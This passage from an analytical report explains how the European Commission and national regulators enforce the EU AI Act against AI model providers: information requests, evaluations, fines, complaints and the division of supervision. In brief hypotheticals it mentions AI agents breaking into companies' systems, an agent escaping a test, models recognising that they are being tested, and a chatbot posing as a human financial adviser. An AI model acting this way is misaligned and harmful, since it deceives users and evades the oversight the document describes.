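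Article 91 applies only to a model's provider and the provider's representative. Suppose the AI Office doubts a provider's claim that training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the upper tier. The cloud company that rented out the chips could check the claim against its invoices, but Article 91 does not oblige it to answer. Outside evaluators and companies whose systems an AI agent has entered can also help voluntarily, but they are not obliged to answer under Article 91 either. The Commission also cannot use the article to question a provider's engineers in person.

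### Evaluating a model

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office can evaluate any GPAI model to check its provider's compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate an upper-tier model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, without requesting information first.

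A dangerous model below the upper tier is a harder case. If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is good at designing pathogens, the Office cannot use the second ground, and the first covers only the provider's compliance. But the Scientific Panel can alert the Office that a model appears to meet the conditions for the upper tier. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's edition, then allows the Commission to use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which should include an evaluation. The panel could help the Office deal with dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold, if it notices them.

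The Act allows the Commission to request access to a model through application programming interfaces (APIs), which customers' software uses to connect to the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what this access can include. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began to apply.

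| Form of access | What evaluators could use it for |
|---|---|
| API | Running tests as a customer would |
| Internal access, including everything employees can reach | Testing versions without the public safeguards |
| Source code | Checking how the company trains and runs the model |
| Model weights | Fine-tuning the model to see how easily its safeguards come off |
| Hosting infrastructure | Checking how well the company protects the weights |
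| The system's state while it runs | Looking for signs that the model recognises a test |

Access to the weights is the most important addition. A language model's abilities are in its weights, so an evaluator could learn little about what the model can do from the source code alone.

The Commission's decision must specify the type of access and the deadline, and can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not delay the tests. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The Commission may also require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and train its model to pass them.

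The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list or through public procurement, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, earlier appointments, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. This is a sensible compromise because, as Christoph notes, few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and a strict ban on such ties would exclude some of the most knowledgeable.

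### Ordering changes

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk"
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

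These requests are orders in practice, since the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for the upper tier. The Commission can therefore order Google or OpenAI to publish the list of domains missing from its training summary, which Article 53 requires. But it can order a company to file an overdue incident report or improve the security of its weights only if the order counts as risk mitigation and follows an evaluation. Those duties come from Article 55 and matter most for public safety. The Commission can still fine the company for breaching that article, request the facts of the incident under Article 91 or restrict the model.

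Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request mitigation but not before it can request a recall. Suppose criminals use a model to break into hospital networks. The obvious remedy is to make the provider monitor users' requests more closely, but the AI Office would first have to consult the Board and evaluate the model, even if the provider admitted the misuse. Meanwhile, the Commission could ask the provider to withdraw the model from the European market.

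A provider could challenge such a withdrawal as disproportionate, arguing that the Commission had skipped a milder remedy only because it had not met the condition for using it. A temporary restriction during the evaluation would be easier to defend. The evaluation also need not take long. Requesting special access under Article 92 is optional, so the Office could test a model that is already on sale through an ordinary customer account. For public models, the requirement of a prior evaluation therefore delays the Commission but leaves no real gap in its powers, which makes it less serious than the omission of Article 55.

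Commitments can avoid both problems. If an upper-tier provider offers to mitigate a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. It does not need an evaluation or proof of a breach. Christoph compares this to how companies can settle investigations under EU competition law.

The consequences of breaking a binding commitment are less clear. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but does not mention commitments the provider itself offered. By contrast, the Digital Omnibus expressly made broken commitments about AI systems punishable. The Commission can reopen the case against a model provider, but it might then have to prove the original breach or persuade the Court of Justice that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure.

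### Fines

Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose it on a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act
- does not comply with an information request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
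- does not carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- does not give access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover rather than 3%. The rules for AI systems limit fines on small companies to the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 does not. Under Article 101, small companies can rely only on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

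Christoph reports a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that refuse information or access. Article 101 contains no such limit. The figures match those in Article 99 for giving false information about AI systems, which may explain the mistake. A 1% limit would reduce the maximum fine for the company with a turnover of €20 billion from €600 million to €200 million. It would also give companies a reason to refuse access, because the penalty for hiding a breach would be smaller than the penalty for the breach itself.

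The maximum also depends on whose turnover counts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* interprets the 3% as a share of the whole group's turnover, but Article 101 refers only to the turnover of "providers". OpenAI and Google both name an Irish subsidiary as the provider in their training summaries. If such a subsidiary had a turnover of €100 million and its group had €20 billion, the maximum would be €15 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counted and €600 million if the group's did. Freshfields' reading makes more sense, because fines must be "dissuasive" and a group could otherwise limit its liability by choosing a small subsidiary as the provider.

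The requirement of intent or negligence gives providers another defence. A provider that did not report a borderline incident could argue that it had reasonably misread an unclear definition. This argument would be weaker once the Commission had published an interpretation of that definition.

Article 101 also refers to a "periodic penalty payment", a sum that grows each day until a company complies. But that sentence only explains how to set the amount, and the list of powers before it mentions only fines. The implementing regulation also sets time limits for periodic penalties on model providers, but it cannot create a power that is not in the Act. The Omnibus explicitly granted the power to impose periodic penalties for AI systems.

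Daily penalties would be most useful against a company that refuses access to a model. With a single fine, the Commission has to decide how large a penalty the refusal deserves, and the company may still refuse after paying. The Commission could request access again and seek another fine, but each fine requires its own preliminary findings and time for the company to reply. The duration of a breach affects the size of the fine, but the fine does not grow automatically with each day of refusal.

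### From preliminary findings to a decision

The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. Once it has evidence of a breach, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission may extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons, and may ignore anything that arrives late. The implementing regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

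The provider can see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings, and it gets the documents mentioned in them with other parties' business secrets removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they must not show it to the provider. They must inform the Commission if they take a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation. The provider can therefore test the evidence against it without learning its competitors' secrets, but its own engineers, who know the model best, cannot see everything.

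The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. If a company gives a misleading answer in March 2027, the deadline is March 2032. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, so a request in March 2030 would move the deadline to March 2035. The final limit is ten years, in this case March 2037, plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice. For a continuing breach, the period begins when the breach ends.

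The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a decision. It can reopen the case if, for instance, the provider misled it or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

### Industry's objections

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation in March 2026. In its *Consultation Response* (2026), CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, accepted the need for procedural rules but objected to much of the draft. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) confirms several of the draft's terms, including a minimum of 14 days for replies.

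| What CCIA Europe wanted | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| At least four weeks to reply, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Exceptions to the 50-page limit | No exceptions |
| API access first, deeper access only as a last resort | No order of preference, but access must suit the evaluation's aims |
| No power to switch off logs | Power kept, but only as far as necessary |
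| A right to object to experts | Providers may submit reasoned observations |
| No experts from the Scientific Panel | Still allowed |
| More than a week to object when the Commission plans to disclose information claimed as confidential | One week |
| Reopening of closed cases only for significant new evidence | Wider grounds for reopening |
| No interim measures | Interim measures kept |

The Commission hardly narrowed its own powers, though companies gained a week to reply and a limited say over experts. The Commission can dismiss an expert because of a provider's objection only if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

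CCIA Europe's objection that the Act does not give the Scientific Panel the task of evaluating models is weak, because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. Its warning about switching off logs is better founded, because Article 55 requires companies to protect their models against cyberattack, and an intruder could exploit a period without logs. CCIA Europe suggested evaluating models in a controlled environment that keeps the logs and protects confidentiality in other ways. The final wording allows this, since the Commission can have logs switched off only when necessary.

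### Interim measures

The implementing regulation kept the draft's power to order interim measures. Under Article 5(3), the Commission may order them before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning one that appears justified on first examination. The measures can include preventing a model from reaching the market.

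CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had exceeded its authority, because an implementing regulation can only carry out powers that the Act already grants. The objection has some merit, since Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to write detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings that may lead to fines, and a ban on selling a model does not fall into either category. The recitals of the implementing regulation also do not explain the legal basis for interim measures.

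However, CCIA Europe was wrong to say that the law grants such powers only for AI systems. Article 93 lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a GPAI model without first opening proceedings or evaluating the model. An interim measure is arguably an urgent version of the same power.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but does not mention interim measures under another regulation. If the Commission based an interim measure only on Article 5(3), the provider might ignore the order and argue that it could be fined only for the underlying breach. The Commission would be safer basing any urgent order on Article 93 as well.

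CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. Article 94 of the Act partly addresses this. It gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, including at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect. But authorities may skip that step in urgent cases, which by definition include interim measures.

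### How outsiders can start a case

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the upper tier. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 experts. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. Under Article 90, the Commission may use its powers after an alert but does not have to, although Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations.

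The panel also depends on the AI Office for evidence. The panel cannot demand documents from a company itself and must ask the Commission to request them. The Office first assesses whether the Commission should do so, as Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance* shows. The panel may therefore need the Office's help to prove that the Office is overlooking a dangerous model. It can avoid this by using published research and its members' own tests, since an alert can include information that the panel has gathered on its own initiative.

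Article 89 gives a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model, the right to complain about the model's provider (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*). The European Commission set up a form and an email address for these complaints, described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint may concern any duty in Articles 53 to 55 and must explain why the complainant counts as a downstream provider.

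The ten-person recruitment firm could use this channel if its supplier withheld the information required by Annex XII, but it would have to give its name. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that a provider under investigation can get access to the file, and that the Commission keeps the personal data in it for ten years after closing the case. A small firm is unlikely to complain openly about a supplier that could change its terms or refuse to renew the contract. If the Commission does open proceedings because of the complaint, it must hear the firm's views before closing them.

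Individuals and other organisations can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission expressly excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. A novelist who believes a provider ignores copyright opt-outs therefore has no formal way to complain to the Office, and neither does a researcher who finds an empty field in a training summary. They can still write to the Office, which can investigate on its own initiative.

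Victims of an AI agent also cannot complain to the AI Office unless they are downstream providers, meaning that they use the model in their own products. A company that an agent broke into could complain if it used the same model in one of its products. A volunteer organisation whose website the agent disrupted could not, even if it had better evidence. This is a poor way to select complaints about safety, because the people harmed by a model are often not the people who build products on it.

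Employees and others with a professional connection to a model provider can use the Commission's whistleblower tool to report breaches anonymously, in any EU language, and to answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. These reports are probably the AI Office's most valuable source of information, because an engineer may know that a company understated its training compute or ignored a failed test, which an outsider could not easily discover.

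### Entering premises and preserving evidence

Articles 88 to 94 do not allow officials to enter a model provider's offices. The Commission can request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model for technical evaluation, but this does not entitle officials to search filing cabinets or question staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* shows that the Omnibus introduced on-site inspections only for the AI systems that the Office supervises. The power to order companies to retain data is also limited to those systems.

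The Commission's inability to order companies to preserve evidence may matter more than its inability to enter their buildings. After an agent escapes from a test, the best evidence is the log of its actions, which the developer controls and may routinely delete after a few weeks. The Commission can request the log immediately, but it cannot order the company to keep all other records in case they become relevant. The Code of Practice's five-year rule for incident records binds only signatories, and they must first recognise that an incident has occurred.

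Companies that make both a model and a product are more exposed to inspections. In an inspection concerning ChatGPT, for example, officials might find documents about the model inside it. Article 75a restricts the use of such information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which includes the rules on models. A company that sells only access to a model could avoid such inspections. Inspections also cover only premises in the EU, and the leading developers have most of their research staff and computers elsewhere.

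### Stopping a model before release

The power to prevent a model "from being made available on the market" suggests that the Commission can act before a release. But an interim measure requires an apparent infringement by a provider, and it is disputed whether a company with an unreleased model is a provider.

A missed notification would be the clearest infringement before release, because the Article 52 deadline can pass before training starts. That deadline would make little sense if a company became a provider only on the day of release. If a developer concealed a large model until a week before launch, the Commission would have a good argument for delaying the launch.

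The case is harder if the developer has notified the model but the AI Office considers its safeguards too weak. In the earlier example, a company shares its safety framework in March 2027 and releases the model on 6 September. If the Office concluded in July that the safeguards were inadequate, it could open a structured dialogue and ask for commitments. If the company refused, the Commission would have to argue that Article 55 already applied. That argument is easier to make if an earlier version from the same pre-training run is on sale.

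Alternatively, the Commission could prepare an order and issue it on the morning of 6 September, when the company would undoubtedly be a provider. Losing a few hours might be acceptable for a chatbot, but the order would probably come too late for a model with downloadable weights. Neither kind of order would stop the company from launching the model in other countries.

### Companies with no presence in the EU

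Article 2, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, applies the Act to companies that place GPAI models on the EU market, whether they are established "in the Union or in a third country". A Commission order therefore binds a developer in Hangzhou as much as one in Paris, but whether the Commission can enforce it depends on what the developer has in Europe.

The Commission can send its requests to a provider's authorised representative in the EU, but Article 101 lets it fine only the provider. A decision imposing a fine is enforceable in every member state, so the Commission can collect from OpenAI or Google, which have Irish subsidiaries and European revenue. A court in China or the United States has no general duty to enforce an EU fine against a company whose assets are there.

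The Commission can threaten to exclude a foreign company from the market, but the threat works only if the company values its European business. A developer outside the EU might publish a model's weights for free, earn nothing in Europe and never appoint a representative. If the model is in the upper tier, the developer would be breaching Article 54, and the Commission could order it to appoint a representative. If the developer ignored the order, the Commission could fine it up to €15 million, or more if the developer is large, but might be unable to collect the money. The Commission also cannot use Article 93 to make a website that hosts the weights remove them, because the article covers only orders to providers.

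## What national regulators can do that the AI Office cannot, and the reverse

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national regulators supervise most AI systems. Article 70 of the Act requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority. A state that names several must choose one as its single point of contact for the Commission, other countries and the public.

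*Article 74* (European Commission edition) determines who supervises certain systems. The regulator of medical devices normally also supervises the AI in them, and a bank's financial supervisor oversees the high-risk AI used in its financial services. For policing, border control and the courts, a state must choose its data protection authority or an equally independent body. The article has no such rule for recruitment tools, so each government decides who supervises them.

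### The systems that moved to the AI Office

*Article 75*, in the European Commission's edition, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems, such as ChatGPT, that are built on a GPAI model from the same company or from another company in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group).

The second group consists of systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission designates these services, and the threshold is 10% of the EU's population (Peers, 2026). If a marketplace of that size adds a shopping assistant, the AI Office supervises the assistant even if it runs on another company's model.

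The Digital Omnibus on AI made the Office's responsibility exclusive and extended it to corporate groups. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the new arrangement has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed it to reduce the number of regulators a model developer has to deal with.

National authorities keep four kinds of system that would otherwise belong to the first group:

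- systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- high-risk systems used in running critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

The third exception seems to contain a drafting mistake, because Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions. On a literal reading, no police system could meet the condition. This will rarely matter, since few police forces train general-purpose models. The exception does work for banks. If a bank trains its own language model and builds a loan-scoring tool on it, the financial supervisor remains responsible.

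The AI Office oversees a system's provider, but it oversees a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) only if the deployer belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. If a Latvian employer used a chatbot to infer its employees' emotions at work, which the Act generally bans, the Latvian authority would deal with the employer and the AI Office would deal with the chatbot's maker.

A takeover can also change who supervises a system. If a model company bought the ten-person firm from the earlier chapters, supervision of the firm's recruitment tool would move from a national regulator to the AI Office, even if the software stayed the same.

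### The powers compared

The AI Office has different powers over systems and over models, so the table lists them separately.

| | National authority | AI Office, for systems | AI Office, for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Most AI systems | Systems on a company's own model or in very large platforms | All GPAI models |
| Documents | Full access to the documentation and data sets of high-risk systems | Same | Required documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance |
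| Source code | High-risk systems only, if other checks are not enough | Same | As part of an evaluation |
| Entry to premises | Yes | Yes, within the EU | No |
| Market withdrawal | Yes, in its own country | Yes, after notifying the national authority | Yes |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | Same, plus daily penalties | €15 million or 3% |
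| Independence from government | Must act independently, but may be part of a government | Part of the Commission | Part of the Commission |
| Right of complaint | Anyone | Anyone | Downstream providers |

The AI Office can threaten a company with a larger fine over its products than over its models. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion if its chatbot broke one of the Act's bans, and up to €600 million if it ignored its duties for the model behind the chatbot.

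Article 70 requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it does not require them to be separate from the government. Ireland's single point of contact is the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. That minister also has an interest in keeping technology companies in Ireland. The AI Office is further from any national government, but it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements and promotes the European AI industry.

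### A chatbot from the company that made its model

Suppose a company builds a chatbot on its own AI model, and the chatbot tells a user in Latvia that it is a human financial adviser. Providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. Only the AI Office can enforce that duty against this company, because it made both the chatbot and the model.

Article 85, in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority". Here that is the AI Office, so the user should write to it. If she writes instead to Latvia's contact point, the Consumer Rights Protection Centre, it can ask the Office to take up the case. In its request, the Centre must name the company, describe the facts and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion.

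The Office has four months from receiving the request to say whether it intends to use its powers. It can decline if it gives reasons, and if it opens an investigation, it has no deadline for finishing. Article 75a, in the Omnibus text, also lets an authority that only has "reason to suspect" a breach write to the Office, but sets no deadline for a reply.

The AI Office can begin with a "simple request" for information. A company may ignore the request, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The Office must adopt a formal decision to make an answer compulsory. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the member states added these procedures and inspection powers like those in competition law during the negotiations.

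The AI Office depends on national authorities for practical help even when it has exclusive responsibility for an AI system. If a company's European office is in Dublin, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority before inspecting it. If the company obstructs the inspection, the Irish authority must help, calling the police where appropriate. Where national law requires a warrant, a judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's file. The Office must also notify the Latvian authority before removing the company's chatbot from the Latvian market.

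### A recruitment tool built on another company's model

A national regulator remains responsible for the ten-person firm's recruitment tool because another company made the model. In 2028, once the high-risk rules apply, a rejected applicant might complain that the tool ranks women lower than men.

The regulator can demand full access to the tool's documentation and to the data the firm used to develop and test it. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found the documents and tests insufficient. But the firm can only hand over the information it has about the model, which consists largely of broad ranges and ticked boxes. The regulator may therefore be able to establish that the tool disadvantages women without learning why.

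Article 75(3) provides a way to get the missing information:

1. The regulator makes "all appropriate efforts" to obtain it.
2. If it still cannot conclude its investigation, it sends the AI Office a reasoned request.
3. The Office obtains the information from the model company, unless it already has it.
4. "Without delay, and in any event within 30 days", the Office sends the regulator whatever it considers relevant to whether the tool complies.

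The deadline is short because the Office normally has to get the documentation from the model company. If the Office gave the company three weeks to reply, it would have nine days left to read the answer and pass on the relevant parts. The Office also decides what is relevant, although the regulator knows the case better. A regulator that wants the model's gender-bias test results should therefore ask for them specifically and explain why they are relevant to the tool.

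Suppose the answer shows that the bias comes from the model. Under Article 79, the regulator can give the firm at most 15 working days to correct the tool or take it off the market. If the firm does neither, the regulator can ban the tool in its own country and inform the other countries. If neither the Commission nor another country objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities must take similar measures, so a regulator in a small country can get a recruitment tool removed from the whole EU market.

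A national regulator cannot order the model's provider to change anything, and the AI Office probably could not either, because Chapter V has no general rule against biased models. The Office could demand better documentation, or ask for mitigation if the bias amounted to a systemic risk, though the provider would probably dispute that it did.

If 30 firms had built recruitment tools on the model, their regulators might investigate the same fault 30 times. Article 74 allows joint investigations, coordinated by the AI Office, of categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two countries. A joint investigation would save work, but the orders would still go to the 30 firms, and another firm could start using the same model afterwards. This is a coverage gap, because no authority has a clear duty to enforce against the model's provider, the company best placed to correct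 the fault.

### An agent built from several companies' models

*AI Agents Under EU Law* stresses that an agent and the model it runs on can have different providers. An agent that uses models from three other companies can involve four providers.

A software firm in Vilnius might have an agent that handles invoices using three models, one to plan the work, one to read scanned documents and one to write emails. Lithuania's regulator supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the models. If the agent pays a forged invoice, the fault could lie in any of the models or in how the firm connected them. The planning model might have acted on a payment instruction that the reading model had copied correctly from the forgery, in which case each model did its own task well.

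The Lithuanian regulator could not use the 30-day procedure because ordinary accounting is not a high-risk use. If the agent also assessed the creditworthiness of individual customers, it would be a high-risk system, and the regulator could ask the AI Office for information about all three models. Even then, the agent's own logs would probably be more useful than three sets of documentation, which might not explain a failure that occurred only when the models worked together.

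*Regulating AI Agents* calls this the many-hands problem and argues that disclosure duties on each provider do not solve it. It also warns that dividing authority between national regulators and the AI Office could delay intervention. The warning about delay applies more strongly to agents that can do many kinds of work. Under Article 75(2), national authorities that have sufficient reason to think a general-purpose system breaks the rules must cooperate with the AI Office in evaluating it, if the system can be used directly for a high-risk purpose. But the article does not specify who leads the evaluation or what happens if the authorities disagree.

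It is even less clear who supervises an agent that combines its maker's own model with a rival's. Article 75 covers systems for which "the model and the system are developed by the same provider", but does not specify whether a system qualifies when only one of its models comes from that provider.

If an agent that uses several models falls under the AI Office when just one of them comes from the agent's own provider, a company could move its agent there by adding a small general-purpose model of its own. If every model must come from that provider, the company could move the agent back to a national regulator by adding a rival's model. Some agents choose between models according to the task or the price, so an ordinary software update could change which authority supervises them. Article 75 has no rule for transferring an investigation when this happens.

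The best reading would depend on which model does most of the agent's work, because that is the model a supervisor most needs to understand. The Commission could say so in guidance, which would take little effort and save authorities from having to argue the point during a case. So far, it has called its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary".

### How far member states have got

National authorities can act only once governments have named them, which they were due to do by 2 August 2025. In April 2026, the Commission's official list showed single points of contact for eight of the 27 member states: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The decisions in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still awaited final adoption. The entries for France, Germany and Poland were blank.

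An unofficial count by artificialintelligenceact.eu, updated on 17 June 2026, also includes market surveillance and notifying authorities. In that count, the position was clear in nine countries, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Austria was among the six because it had not appointed the authorities, though it had an advice desk for companies.

The official total may have risen since April. For example, the *Single Point of Contact* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, now describes a German contact point. According to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), Denmark still had no national supervisor for the newly applicable rules on 6 August 2026, so Danes could not complain to a domestic authority about chatbots that pose as people or about unlabelled deepfakes.

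A country without national authorities and a single point of contact has no domestic supervisor for the recruitment tool and less influence over the AI Office's supervision of ChatGPT. National requests to investigate a company's own chatbot have to go through the single point of contact, and the Office relies on national authorities for help with inspections.

All 27 member states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities. But the Omnibus requires these bodies to request AI Act documents through the relevant market surveillance authority. If a government has not appointed that authority, its equality authority has no national regulator to ask for the documents, though it can still use any powers it has under other laws to question the company directly.

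The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a state that has failed to name its authorities. Governments have until December 2027 to prepare for the hardest part of the work, the postponed high-risk rules, but the Act's bans and its rules on chatbots and deepfakes already apply. After naming authorities, governments also have to organise cooperation between regulators in different sectors and countries, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that they are struggling to do so.

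### The case for and against central enforcement

The main argument for a central regulator comes from experience with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018, a company active across the EU has dealt mainly with the data protection authority in the country where it has its main European establishment. For several of the largest technology companies that country is Ireland, and critics have long accused the Irish authority of being slow and lenient.

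The WhatsApp case shows why. The Irish authority opened its investigation in December 2018 and later proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other national authorities objected that this was far too low, and the board on which they all sit made the Irish authority reconsider. The correction took months, and the final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million.

The AI Act has no lead authority for ordinary systems, so twenty-seven regulators may interpret the same rule differently. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) surveys national AI laws and bills and concludes that national enforcement now tests the single market more than the rules themselves do.

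Central enforcement also makes better use of scarce experts. If each member state hired five people who could test advanced models, together they would employ 135, roughly as many as work in the AI Office. Most would duplicate each other's work, because a language model's ability to help with a cyberattack is the same in every member state.

Some harms differ from country to country. A chatbot may give good medical advice in English and dangerous advice in Latvian, and officials in Brussels are less likely to notice. The reporting rules make this worse. If a model provider sold its own recruitment tool and a serious incident occurred in Latvia, the provider would report it to the AI Office. The Office would have to forward the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based, which might be Ireland. Article 75 does not require the Office to inform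 Latvia.

The more serious objection is that enforcement depends on one office. No national authority can take over a case, even if the AI Office is short of staff or the Commission wants to avoid a trade dispute with the United States. The Omnibus requires that the Office receive "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure.

The GDPR's history supports this objection too. The Irish authority became a bottleneck because other regulators could not take over its cases, and the Omnibus has put the AI Office in a similar position. Other data protection authorities could at least object to the Irish authority's WhatsApp fine and force a joint decision, whereas under Article 75 national regulators can only ask the AI Office to act and receive its reasons if it refuses.

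The GDPR has an emergency procedure that lets a national authority impose temporary measures for up to three months, even if another authority leads the case. In March 2023, when OpenAI had no European establishment and therefore no lead authority, Italy's data protection authority quickly ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and control. A national AI regulator could not now take similar action against OpenAI under the AI Act.

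On balance, central supervision is right for models and for chatbots made by model companies, because they are expensive to test and mostly work the same way everywhere, but it should not be exclusive. Legislators could keep the AI Office in charge but let national authorities impose temporary measures in urgent cases or when the Office misses its four-month deadline. Companies would face some risk of conflicting orders, but only for a few months at a time.

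### Grok and the other EU laws

The AI Act is only one of the laws that apply to a widely used chatbot. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into the social network X over Grok, the xAI chatbot built into it. Users had made Grok produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Commission wanted to know whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of offering Grok's functions on its platform.

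The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models, but the Digital Services Act let it act about six months sooner because X is a very large online platform and must manage the risks its service creates. More rules have since become enforceable, so similar conduct today could lead to four different cases.

| Law | What officials would examine | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
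| DSA | How X manages the risks of having Grok on its platform | Commission | 6% of turnover |
| AI Act, bans | Whether Grok generates intimate images of identifiable people without consent | AI Office | €35 million or 7% |
| AI Act, Chapter V | The model's documentation and, if it is in the upper tier, its systemic risks | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| GDPR | Whether the companies process people's data lawfully | Data protection authorities, led by Ireland's for X | €20 million or 4% |

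The Omnibus added the ban on generating such images to Article 5, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. The AI Office enforces it against Grok, because Grok is part of a very large platform and runs on a model from the same corporate group. If a small developer uses someone else's open-weight model to build an app that undresses people in photographs, a national regulator has to enforce the ban instead.

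The DSA applies to Grok only through X. The Commission could use it to make X restrict Grok's image functions on the platform, but it would need Chapter V of the AI Act, which sets the rules on models, to make xAI document the model's training or change the version it sells to other companies. Those rules do not cover how X's algorithms spread the images Grok makes.

The Omnibus recitals cover how these cases should fit together. An examination of an AI system on a very large platform should start with the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires. Authorities should also consider earlier final fines for the same conduct, so that the total remains proportionate.

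Commission officials may use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If the officials investigating X under the DSA received an internal test showing that Grok's safeguards were easy to bypass, the AI Office could not use that test against xAI without X's consent. It would have to obtain the test again through its own powers, even though both teams work for the Commission.

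## What the AI Office has done since August 2026

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the Commission sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. By 6 December 2026, it had announced no fines, compulsory model evaluations, or formal proceedings against model providers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January.

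A request for information is a set of questions, and a company that receives one is not necessarily under suspicion. In formal proceedings, the Commission examines whether a particular company has broken the law, and the case can end in a fine. News reports often use "investigation" for both.

### The first requests

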